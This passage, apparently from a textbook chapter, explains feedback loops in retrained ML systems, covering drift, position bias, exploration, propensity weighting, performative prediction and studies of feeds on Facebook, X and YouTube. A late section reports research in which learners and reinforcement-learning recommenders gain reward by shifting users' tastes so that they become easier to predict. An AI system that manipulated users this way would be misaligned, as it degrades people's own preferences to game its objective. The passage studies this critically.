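The pandemic made many models inaccurate within days. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, predicts whether a product will be on the shelf when its shopper gets to the store. Fortune reported in June 2020 that the accuracy of these predictions had fallen from 93% to 61% as people hoarded goods. Instacart responded by training on about ten days of data instead of several weeks.

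The shorter window probably helped more than extra retraining could have. A model that retrains every night on the last 30 days is still learning mostly from normal shopping two weeks after a lockdown begins. With a ten-day window, half the data comes from the lockdown after five days. But a shorter window also gives the model less data on each product, and the model soon loses what it learned about normal shopping, which will be useful again when the lockdown ends.

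In hospitals it was less clear that anything was wrong with the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 24 American hospitals. After the first Covid cases, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model may have been mistaking Covid for sepsis, but the hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Retraining could not have settled this in the first weeks, because there were few patients with a confirmed outcome to learn from. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its sepsis model off in April 2020.

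### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It estimated what each house would sell for a few months later, made the owner an offer, did some repairs and resold it. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

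Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected. Prices rose very quickly in the first half of 2021 and then more slowly, which is consistent with drift. But the Wall Street Journal reported that managers, worried about falling behind competitors, had raised offers above what the pricing system recommended. A shortage of builders also left Zillow holding houses for longer than planned. Its competitor Opendoor faced the same market and stayed in business, which suggests Zillow's own decisions made the losses worse.

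More frequent retraining would have done little to prevent Zillow's losses. When a model forecasts prices six months ahead, the newest forecast whose result is known is six months old, even if the model retrains every night. In the summer of 2021, those results came from a period of rapid growth, so they would have encouraged higher offers. Newly agreed sales would have revealed the slowdown sooner, and a model that learned from them might have reduced the losses somewhat. But owners were more likely to accept an offer when it was too high, so Zillow disproportionately bought houses it had overvalued. Buying fewer houses until it had resold the first ones would have limited the losses more than any change to the model.

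## Learning from data the system itself selected

Zillow learned resale prices only for the houses it bought, and ad systems and recommenders have the same problem with every page they serve. They log outcomes for the few items the model ranked highest, but not for the thousands it passed over. Even for the items shown, the outcome depends partly on their position on the page.

### How a slot turns into a quality score

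Suppose a shop's page lists two pairs of running shoes that people like equally. Of the users who look at either pair, 10% click on it. Everyone looks at the top slot, but only half look at the one below it, so the upper pair gets a click on 10% of page views and the lower pair on 5%. The usual model of such clicks is a product:

P(click) = P(the user looks at the slot) × P(click, if the user looks)

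This effect is called position bias. When the shop retrains its ranker on the log, a model trained only on which pair appeared and whether the user clicked will learn click rates of 10% and 5%. It will put the same pair on top again and collect another day of data with the same gap. The original order may have been an accident, such as two lucky clicks on the first morning, but after a month the log will contain a great deal of data supporting it. Progressive validation won't reveal the mistake, because the model's predictions will match the observed click rates until somebody swaps the positions of the two pairs.

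A better product can be stuck in the same way. If 15% of the people who look at the lower pair click on it, its click rate is only 7.5%. In this layout, a pair must be more than twice as good as its rival to rise from the lower slot. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an item's position can affect its click probability more than its relevance does.

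### Giving position its own term

The simplest correction is to include the slot in the training data and then score every item as if it were in the same slot when ranking. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this approach for ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with one factor for the position and another for the ad and the query.

Two explanations fit the log in the shoe example perfectly. Either the lower slot has a factor of 0.5 and the pairs are equally appealing, or it has a factor of 1 and the lower pair is half as appealing. More data can't distinguish them while each pair stays in its slot. If the shop swaps the shoes on 1% of page views, and each pair is clicked 10% of the time on top and 5% of the time below, the first explanation is right. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) cites both this kind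 of randomisation and methods that estimate the effects of position and relevance together from ordinary logs. Those methods need items that have appeared in several slots for reasons other than deliberate randomisation.

Some researchers also assume a simple formula for how users' attention falls with rank. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) models the chance that a user looks at rank *k* as (1/k)^η, which leaves only η to estimate. If η is 1, users look at the second result half as often as the first, and at the tenth a tenth as often.

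### Showing ads the model is unsure about

Modelling position cannot correct the estimates for items that the system never shows. Suppose two ads both have a true click rate of 2%, but the model estimates 3% for one and 1% for the other. The system shows the first ad, and the click data soon bring its estimate down to 2%. The estimate for the second ad stays at 1% because the system never shows it and so collects no data on it. Retraining on such a log removes overestimates much faster than underestimates.

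Exploration is the remedy, and to use it sparingly a system needs to know which of its predictions are unreliable. McMahan and colleagues found standard confidence intervals impractical for Google's ads, partly because the usual calculation inverts a matrix with billions of rows. They used the learning rates instead, which the system already had for every feature. Their uncertainty score is the sum of the learning rates of the features that are present:

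u = Σ ηᵢ · xᵢ

Training on one example changes each weight by ηᵢ · (p − y) · xᵢ, and p − y is always between −1 and 1. So the score *u* is the most that one more example could change the sum that the model converts into a probability. If the country's weight has a learning rate of 0.001 and the query word's has 0.01, an ad that has never appeared, whose weight starts with a rate of 0.1, gets a score of 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.111. An ad with a long record and a rate of 0.002 gets 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.013. Computing *u* takes about as long as making a prediction.

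Google needed the true click probabilities to test the score, but logs don't contain them. So its engineers trained a model on real data, replaced the real clicks with random ones drawn using that model's predictions as the true rates, and trained the usual algorithm on these artificial clicks. The algorithm's errors were strongly correlated with *u*, which did about as well as training 32 models on random subsamples, a method that takes much more computation. The test somewhat favors the score, because the artificial clicks came from a model much like the one being tested, and real users may not behave that way.

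McMahan and colleagues don't report how the auction used the score or what the exploration cost. The auction could add a multiple of *u* to the model's sum when choosing ads. Adding 5*u* would make a new ad with an estimate of 2% compete as if it had 3.4%, while the established ad would rise only to 2.1%. The bonus shrinks as the new ad collects showings. An app store described in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) similarly gives new advertisers a high initial quality score. Of the advertisers that entered in one week, 80% had at least 100 showings within six months. But 100 showings don't provide much evidence, since an ad with a 2% response rate would get only about two responses.

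### A small stream of random videos

A system can also choose some items independently of the model. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent stream of such items at Kuaishou. With a small fixed probability, the recommender picks one video uniformly at random from all the candidates and inserts it at a random place in the user's feed. It stores the responses to these videos separately. Because the choice doesn't depend on popularity, position or past behaviour, the responses are free of the ranker's preferences. With millions of videos, each one gets very few random showings, so the model learns more from the stream about kinds of videos than about any single one.

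There is far too little random data to train a large recommender, so Kuaishou trains two connected networks. The first learns from the ordinary log. The second learns from the random data, takes the first network's internal representation of each case as an input, and makes the final predictions. A penalty pulls the second network's internal representation towards the first's, but only on examples where the first predicts better.

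A test on public music ratings from Yahoo shows why ordinary validation is misleading here. On songs that users had picked themselves, the full model had a per-user AUC of 0.654, slightly below the 0.657 of its part trained on ordinary data, so an engineer who tested only on ordinary logs would have rejected the full model. On randomly chosen songs, the full model scored 0.684 and the part trained on ordinary data scored 0.646.

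In an A/B test on 10% of Kuaishou's users, the new method raised the number of daily users by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%) and the main measure of retention by 0.029%. Completed plays rose by 0.277%, and watch time didn't change significantly. Zhang and colleagues say that the random videos are a negligible share of the feed, but they don't say how many there are or how much is lost by showing them.

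### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

When a system makes some choices at random and records the probabilities, engineers can use the log to estimate how a different system would have done. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, weights each logged event by the inverse of its propensity, the probability it had of happening. Google's correction for discarded non-clicks follows the same logic. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses such weights to correct for position. In the shoe example, a click in the lower slot counts as two (1/0.5), so 500 clicks from 10,000 page views become 1,000, and both pairs score 10%.

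To evaluate a new way of choosing items, the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · pᵢ* / pᵢ

Here *n* is the number of logged showings, *yᵢ* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, *pᵢ* is the probability with which the old system chose that item, and *pᵢ\** is the probability under the new one. Suppose the old system showed ad A on 90% of 10,000 pages and ad B on the other 10%. A got 450 clicks from 9,000 showings and B got 80 from 1,000, for an overall click rate of 5.3%. For a new system that would show each ad half the time, each click on A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and each click on B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. This gives an estimated click rate of (250 + 400)/10,000, or 6.5%, without showing the new system to any user.

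If the old system had shown B on only 0.1% of pages, B would have appeared ten times, and each click on it would have a weight of 500 and add five percentage points to the estimate. The estimate would be 2.5% with no clicks on B, 7.5% with one, and 12.5% with two. The method is still right on average, but any single estimate is nearly useless. The variance that an ad contributes is roughly (p\*)² · r / p, where *r* is its click rate, so halving *p* doubles the variance.

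Bottou and colleagues deal with this by setting the weight to zero for any example whose weight exceeds a limit, then calculating how much this could change the estimate. In the example, ignoring the ten showings of B leaves an estimate of 2.5% and no information about half of the new system's pages. The true rate must lie between 2.5%, if nobody would click on B, and 52.5%, if everybody would. Collecting more data in the same way would not narrow this range, because the system would have to show B more often.

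The propensities also have to be right. Suppose the shop believes that a quarter of users look at the lower slot, when half do. It multiplies clicks there by four, estimates 20% for the lower pair and moves it to the top. If it retrains on the next day's data alone, the other pair gets the 20% estimate, and the shoes change places every day. *Position bias in features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) found in controlled experiments that the corrected rate can do worse than the raw click rate when the position estimates are wrong, and that its variance grows with the strength of position bias. The paper suggests giving the ranker both rates. Some users also click on the top result simply because they trust the search engine, and dividing by the chance that they looked can't remove those extra clicks.

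### The misleading click rates at Bing

Bottou and colleagues began by drawing a causal graph of Bing's ad system. The user's intent leads to a query, which the model's scores and the auction turn into a page and prices. The intent and the page together lead to clicks. Over time, the page also affects the user's later behavior, advertisers' bids and the model's training data.

In their example, engineers wanted to add a new input to the click model for the second ad on a page, the estimated click probability of the ad above it. They took 2,000 pages on which that estimate was below 15% and 2,000 on which it was higher, and counted clicks on the second ad.

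| Click rate of the second ad | All pages | Second ad has a low estimate | Second ad has a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ad's estimate is below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Top ad's estimate is 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

In the first column, a popular top ad appears to help the ad below it, but in the other two columns it appears to hurt. The likely reason is that people who search intending to buy something click more on every ad. Such searches are more common in the bottom row, where a quarter of the second ads had a high estimate, compared with 9% in the top row. The gaps within the columns could be chance, since they rest on only 273 clicks in all. It is safe to conclude that the apparent benefit disappears in the other two columns, but the evidence that a popular top ad does harm is weak.

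If it does do harm, the new input would make the click model more accurate but probably lose Bing money. The model would lower its estimates for second ads on the pages where people want to buy. More of those ads would then fall below the reserve, the minimum score for a place above the search results, and move to the sidebar, where fewer users notice them. Bottou and colleagues concluded that these figures could not predict the overall result, and that unknown causes might reverse the conclusion again.

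They therefore had Bing multiply the reserve for each page by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. After five weeks and 22 million pages, they could estimate how many ads, clicks and dollars a different reserve would have produced. To check the method, they lowered the reserve by about 18% for a separate group, and the results closely matched the estimate.

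The causal graph also helped reduce the variance. Users never see the scores, so a score can affect clicks only by changing which ads appear and where. If any multiplier between 0.8 and 1.3 would have produced the same page, the clicks on that page are evidence about all of those multipliers. Weighting by the page's probability instead of the multiplier's gave useful estimates over a much wider range of reserves.

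Compared with a control group, randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. Randomisation was therefore cheap, but a small loss could have gone undetected because a few expensive queries make revenue per page very noisy. Bing varied just one setting around its normal value, which is much milder than showing ads at random. It randomised each page view separately, regardless of user, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people who repeatedly saw more ads would use Bing less.

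### How platforms ration exploration

The performance lost to exploration depends heavily on how long the system takes to learn from the results. The games platform Roblox chooses which thumbnail to show for each game with Thompson sampling. This method keeps a range of plausible success rates for each thumbnail, draws a random value from each range and shows the thumbnail with the highest draw. A common default treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a new thumbnail. If the current best thumbnail has a rate of 5%, the new one gets the higher draw 95% of the time until its first results arrive, which takes three to seven hours at Roblox.

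Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, instead choose the starting range so that a new thumbnail beats the current best with a set probability, such as 3% or 10%. They tested this for 20 days, assigning whole games to each version because users of the same game share training data. The share of showings that went to thumbnails that later lost was 64.1% under the old system, 52.1% with the 3% setting and 50.6% with the 10% setting. Both settings raised the share of showings that led to a sufficiently long play by about 0.2%.

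The experiment also ended the old system's practice of discarding the records of all existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so some of the gain must come from that change. New thumbnails won about 72% of the time with either setting, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that most new items are weak. In a simulation with a deliberately bad new item, forcing 3% of traffic to it for one round did almost as well as the new method. Roblox chose the 10% setting, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought their new thumbnails weren't getting a fair trial.

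Alibaba gives new products a fixed budget of showings in three tiers, with rules for promoting and eliminating products. According to *AliBoost* (2025), removing the elimination rule lowered the click-through rate of new products by over 6% and the number that became popular by over 11%. Removing the promotion rule lowered the return on the budget by over 13%.

*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that reserves traffic in which new items compete only with each other. A model predicts how many showings each item needs before the main recommender will select it. Likely successes get only as many as they need, borderline items get the maximum, and unpromising ones get a share that depends on how users respond. This saves showings, but it counts an item as successful only if the main recommender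 selects it, so an item that the recommender wrongly ranks low can still count as a failure after a trial.

Another option is to explore where few people look. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) describes a page with 30 ad slots, with the top ones reserved for proven ads. Reserving three slots rather than 20 speeds up learning but risks more revenue. Limiting exploration to a small A/B test would also protect total revenue, but the users in that test would still get a worse page.

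The benefits of exploration are harder to measure than its drawbacks, because they come later and reach all users. If one group of users is shown more new videos but both groups share a model, only the first group sees the extra bad videos, while both groups get the good ones, so an ordinary A/B test will undervalue exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) used specially designed live experiments on a large commercial platform and found a link between a larger pool of discoverable content and users' long-term satisfaction.

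### Outcomes that no correction can recover

If an item had no chance of appearing, its propensity is zero and there is no outcome to weight. A model can guess from similar items, but the guess is least reliable for the unusual items that most need a trial. Some choices are also not worth trying, such as the ad placements Bottou and colleagues mention that are known to attract fraud. Advertisers whose bids are too low to win are missing from the data too, so Bing couldn't estimate what a click was worth to them. A chatbot's log has the same gap, since it contains reactions only to the answers the chatbot gave.

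A correction fitted to past data may not hold for the ads the system shows next. McMahan and colleagues point out that, without strong extra assumptions, the feedback loop prevents them from giving a theoretical guarantee for the step that matches predicted click rates to observed ones.

Users who leave are the hardest to account for. Suppose a video app starts with 600 football fans and 400 people who prefer cooking, and recommends mostly football. If half of the cooking fans leave, they make up 25% of the remaining users instead of 40%, and the next model's training data will contain even less evidence of interest in cooking. Adding random videos to the feed reaches only the users who stayed. Each random video also appears among others that the old model chose, so the results can't show whether the 200 who left would have stayed for a different feed.

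## How repeated retraining changes users and content

The loss of half the cooking fans comes from a single round of the loop. Over many rounds, an effect like this can grow or die out, depending on how strongly people react to the model and how the model learns from them.

### When the process settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

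Suppose a video app predicts that a user will watch θ minutes of football a day, and shows more football when θ is higher. The user would watch 10 minutes anyway, plus *e* extra minutes for each minute the app predicts. If the company fits each new model to the data that the last one caused, the next prediction is

θ(next) = 10 + e · θ

| *e* | First four predictions, starting from 0 | Where they end |
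|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | They grow without limit |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 |

If the predictions settle, they reach 10/(1 − *e*) minutes, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by *e*. When *e* is 0.5, the distance halves each round. When *e* is 0.9, the model needs 44 rounds to get within a minute of the final value. When *e* is 1.2, the predictions grow every round until the user runs out of free time. A negative *e* describes someone who gets tired of football when the app shows more of it.

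When *e* is 0.5, the final model looks perfect because it predicts 20 minutes and the user watches 20. The company could not tell from its ordinary log that half of this viewing is a response to the app's own predictions. It could measure *e* by raising the prediction for a few randomly chosen users and recording how long they watch.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's weights change by one unit. Two properties of the training loss also matter. The constant β limits how quickly its gradient can change, and γ is its minimum curvature, which keeps each new model close to a single best setting. Retraining settles on one stable model if

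ε < γ/β

and each round then multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the football example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that *e* lies between −1 and 1. Above the limit, there are cases in which retraining never settles. In one of them the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, much as drivers crowd onto a road that an app reports as clear. Each retrain then switches to the other wrong answer.

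Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using records of about 18,000 real borrowers. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky, but these changes did not affect whether they would default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but never settled when they reacted strongly. Because the reactions were assumed, a lender can't use the simulation to find out which case it is in.

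The theorem is hard to apply to a large recommender. It requires a single best setting of the model's parameters, which neural networks don't have, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that retraining can settle on different models depending on where it starts. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But users remember videos that earlier models recommended, and they keep following accounts they found that way.

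### Simulated users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users. At every step, each user chose one item and ten new items arrived. Users had fixed tastes and were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. Some recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps in which users saw only new items in random order. Others first trained after ten such steps, then retrained at every step on all the data so far.

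The simulation measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. If two users each chose 50 items and 25 were the same, they chose 75 different items between them, so the overlap is 25 out of 75, or 33%. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the simulation compared this figure with the overlap under a perfect recommender that knew everyone's tastes. After a single training, choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. With repeated retraining, they stayed too similar, with no extra benefit to users. This happened with four standard methods, from simple popularity rankings to one that learns a vector for each user and item. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like those of users with similar tastes.

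Part of this result follows from the assumptions. On average, the simulated users already knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, so a recommender could give them little new information and could mostly distract them. On a real video app, people have never heard of most of the videos. The version that trained once also had five times as many steps of data from before any recommendations, so the number of retrains was not the only difference between the two versions. Still, the simulation shows that choices can become more alike without anyone's tastes changing.

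*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose tastes change in response to recommendations. The user has an interest score μ for each item, which the formula from Google's ad model converts into a click probability. Each time an item is shown, μ rises by a small amount δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if not. An item with a score of 1 gets a click 73% of the time, so its score rises more often than it falls. With δ set to 0.01, its score typically reaches 3 after about 280 showings, which raises its click rate to 95%. Over the same number of showings, the click rate of an item that starts at −1 typically falls from 27% to 5%.

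Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them, and showing items at random was slowest. Adding a little random noise to an accurate recommender sped this up, because it helped the system find the most self-reinforcing items, but adding more noise slowed it down. The best remedy was to keep adding new items and keep exploring, so that no single item appeared too often.

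In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, interest runs to an extreme only for items where a click raises it, although they say this happens for every item. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowers interest, as when someone has seen enough of a topic, and interest in those items keeps returning towards zero. The assumption that a click increases the appetite for more of the same is plausible for a new hobby but implausible for a purchase such as a washing machine. The simulation also leaves out friends, other apps and interactions between interests.

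### Scores that stand in for satisfaction

Neither simulation covers what happens when the company measures the wrong thing. A company can't observe whether users' time on its service was worthwhile, so it trains on a proxy, a measurable quantity that it hopes will rise and fall with how worthwhile that time was. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

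Different proxies encourage different kinds of content. A system that counts clicks rewards misleading headlines and thumbnails, since people click before they see the content. Partly for this reason, YouTube moved its recommendations from views to watch time in 2012. Watch time penalises misleading thumbnails, but it favours a twenty-minute answer over an equally good two-minute one, and it doesn't show whether people are watching from enjoyment or habit.

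In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and relatives. The Wall Street Journal described the resulting score, which Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", from internal documents in September 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes scored 1,000 points, while one with 200 likes and 50 substantial comments scored 1,700, and those comments could come from an argument or a family announcement.

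According to the Journal, BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material his company made was doing best. The Journal also reported that a Polish political party told Facebook's researchers its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These complaints came from people who wanted more reach, and there was no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change the score caused. This shift didn't require anyone's tastes to change. The publishers responded to the score, and Facebook's next models learned from the posts they had written for it.

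The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. Company researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. If that is right, the extra weight had been doing harm without increasing engagement as intended.

### Experiments on Meta's feeds

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The experiments lasted three months, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources,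 and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the posts that about 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. None of eight measures of attitudes moved noticeably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people usually differ.)

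These null results are strong evidence against the idea that a ranked feed rapidly changes its users' politics. If people's attitudes barely respond to a large change in the feed, the *e* for those attitudes is small, and repeated retraining has little effect to amplify. With *e* at 0.1, the prediction in the football example ends at 11.1 instead of 10.

But the experiments changed the feeds of individual users for three months, while their friends and the publishers they followed were still responding to the ranked feed. By 2020 many participants had also spent years choosing friends and pages with the help of that feed, and the chronological feed showed them the newest posts from those same accounts. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Facebook had also made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election. These changes reduced misinformation in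 the ordinary feed, so the comparison group saw less of it than usual.

### Experiments on X

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

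The ranked feed showed tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) than the chronological feed did. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). They also said they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. For political tweets, engagement therefore did not match users' stated preferences.

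Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, but not whether the feeling lasted. They also ranked the collected tweets by how much users said they valued them. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's views, so users' stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy.

Two later experiments measured attitudes over a longer period. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension, which didn't require X's cooperation, to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Moving these posts down made people feel warmer towards the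 other party, and moving them up made them feel colder, each by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but it took only ten days.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Users who switched the other way did not move back. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

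The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was gone. This would also fit Meta's null results, which came from switching a ranked feed off. The explanation contradicts the theory's assumption that the same model always produces the same data, since a chronological feed now shows different posts to someone who has used the ranked one. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study were a minority and may have been easier to influence. The study also can't distinguish the effect of engagement-based training from that of the particular choices X made in 2023.

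### Audits of YouTube

Many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Outside researchers couldn't change the recommendations, so they used automated accounts to study them. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts by having each watch videos of a particular political leaning. YouTube then recommended videos that matched that leaning, and right-leaning accounts got more extreme recommendations as they followed successive ones. Unlike human viewers, the accounts watched whatever they were programmed to watch and never got bored or annoyed.

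Studies of real viewers found less evidence of such a path. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020. Most of the viewing of extremist channels came from a tiny group who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment, and who usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy real people's viewing histories and then follow YouTube's recommendations, and compared the results with what those people went on to watch. Following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the people's own choices did, especially for the heaviest partisans.

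In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. Later audits therefore can't show what effect its earlier recommendations had. Those audits also counted subscriptions as the viewer's own choice, though an earlier recommendation could have led the viewer to subscribe.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site for nearly 9,000 participants so that their experiment would not depend on YouTube's algorithm. Slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. The sessions were short, so the experiment could not detect changes that take months. The results suggest that recommenders change viewing habits much more readily than beliefs, and the next model trains on those habits.

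### A reward for predictable users

The changes in users described so far were side effects, but Perdomo and colleagues use a small example to show that training can also reward a system for changing users. Suppose football fans click on a certain video 60% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point the model adds to its prediction raises the true click rate by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at 62.5%, where the prediction and the click rate agree. But a model that predicts 66.7% has a slightly lower squared error, 0.2333 instead of 0.2344. Its prediction is too high, since the true rate is only 63.3%, but it has moved the click rate further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict.

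Ordinary retraining would not find this model. The data collected under it would show a click rate of 63.3%, so the next training run would lower the prediction, and later rounds would return it to 62.5%. Retraining settles on a model whose predictions match the outcomes, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows cases where that model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Finding the best one requires comparing models by the results they produce after people have reacted to them.

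Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training procedures lead a learner to change its future data so that its task gets easier. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is always zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now, but makes the first number constant, and so fully predictable, in the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent predicted zero, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, learners trained this way often gave up accuracy now for an easier task later.

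They also built a toy news recommender in which showing a topic always increased interest in it, and users came back less often when the recommender neglected their interests. Selecting among 20 learners made the predictions more accurate but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The drift was built into the simulation, and ordinary training caused it too. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence, had worked in the simple tests but did not work well here.

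Companies also choose between models. In a test like Tencent's, where each version trains on data from its own users, a version that made those users easier to predict would have an advantage, although nobody has reported this happening.

Reinforcement learning over many steps directly creates an incentive to change users' tastes, because the reward includes what the user does later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable. The table gives total engagement under three recommenders, and the value of the chosen items judged by users' initial tastes.

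| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning over the whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by moving people to tastes that were easier to satisfy, and their earlier selves would have found its choices worthless. The first also shifted tastes, but less. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the second recommender and 8% compared with the first, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Either loss is many times larger than the usual gain from a new model, so no company would easily accept it. The penalty also needs a definition of acceptable change. The paper uses people's original tastes and the tastes they would develop if they saw random items as baselines,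 but neither is obviously right for someone who has just come to like a new genre, such as jazz.

The main objection is that this has rarely been shown in a live product. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice, and that they designed their simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to influence users. In a real service, the benefit of changing someone's taste may arrive weeks later, mixed with thousands of other influences, and an algorithm that learns from a few days of behaviour would struggle to detect it. Large engagement gains from reinforcement learning could come from better predictions or from users becoming more predictable, so they don't show that the algorithm changed anyone's taste.

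Good evidence supports the first half of the argument, that a live system can change how its users respond. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, gave groups of Google users different numbers and qualities of search ads for long periods, then showed all the groups the same ads. People who had seen more or worse ads clicked less because they had learned to ignore ads. Google used this finding to halve the number of ads in its mobile search. Engineers chose the ads in these experiments, and no algorithm was rewarded for changing users. But the same comparison would work for a recommender. After a long A/B test, a company could give both groups the same model for a few weeks and check whether one group had become easier to predict.

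## Spam, fraud and abuse: opponents who adapt to each update

Spammers deliberately try to defeat the filter, unlike the people in Google's click data who simply learn to ignore bad ads. They rewrite their messages when too few get through, so a spam filter becomes outdated partly because of its own updates. For example, once a retrained filter blocks messages about cheap watches, the next batch of spam describes the watches differently.

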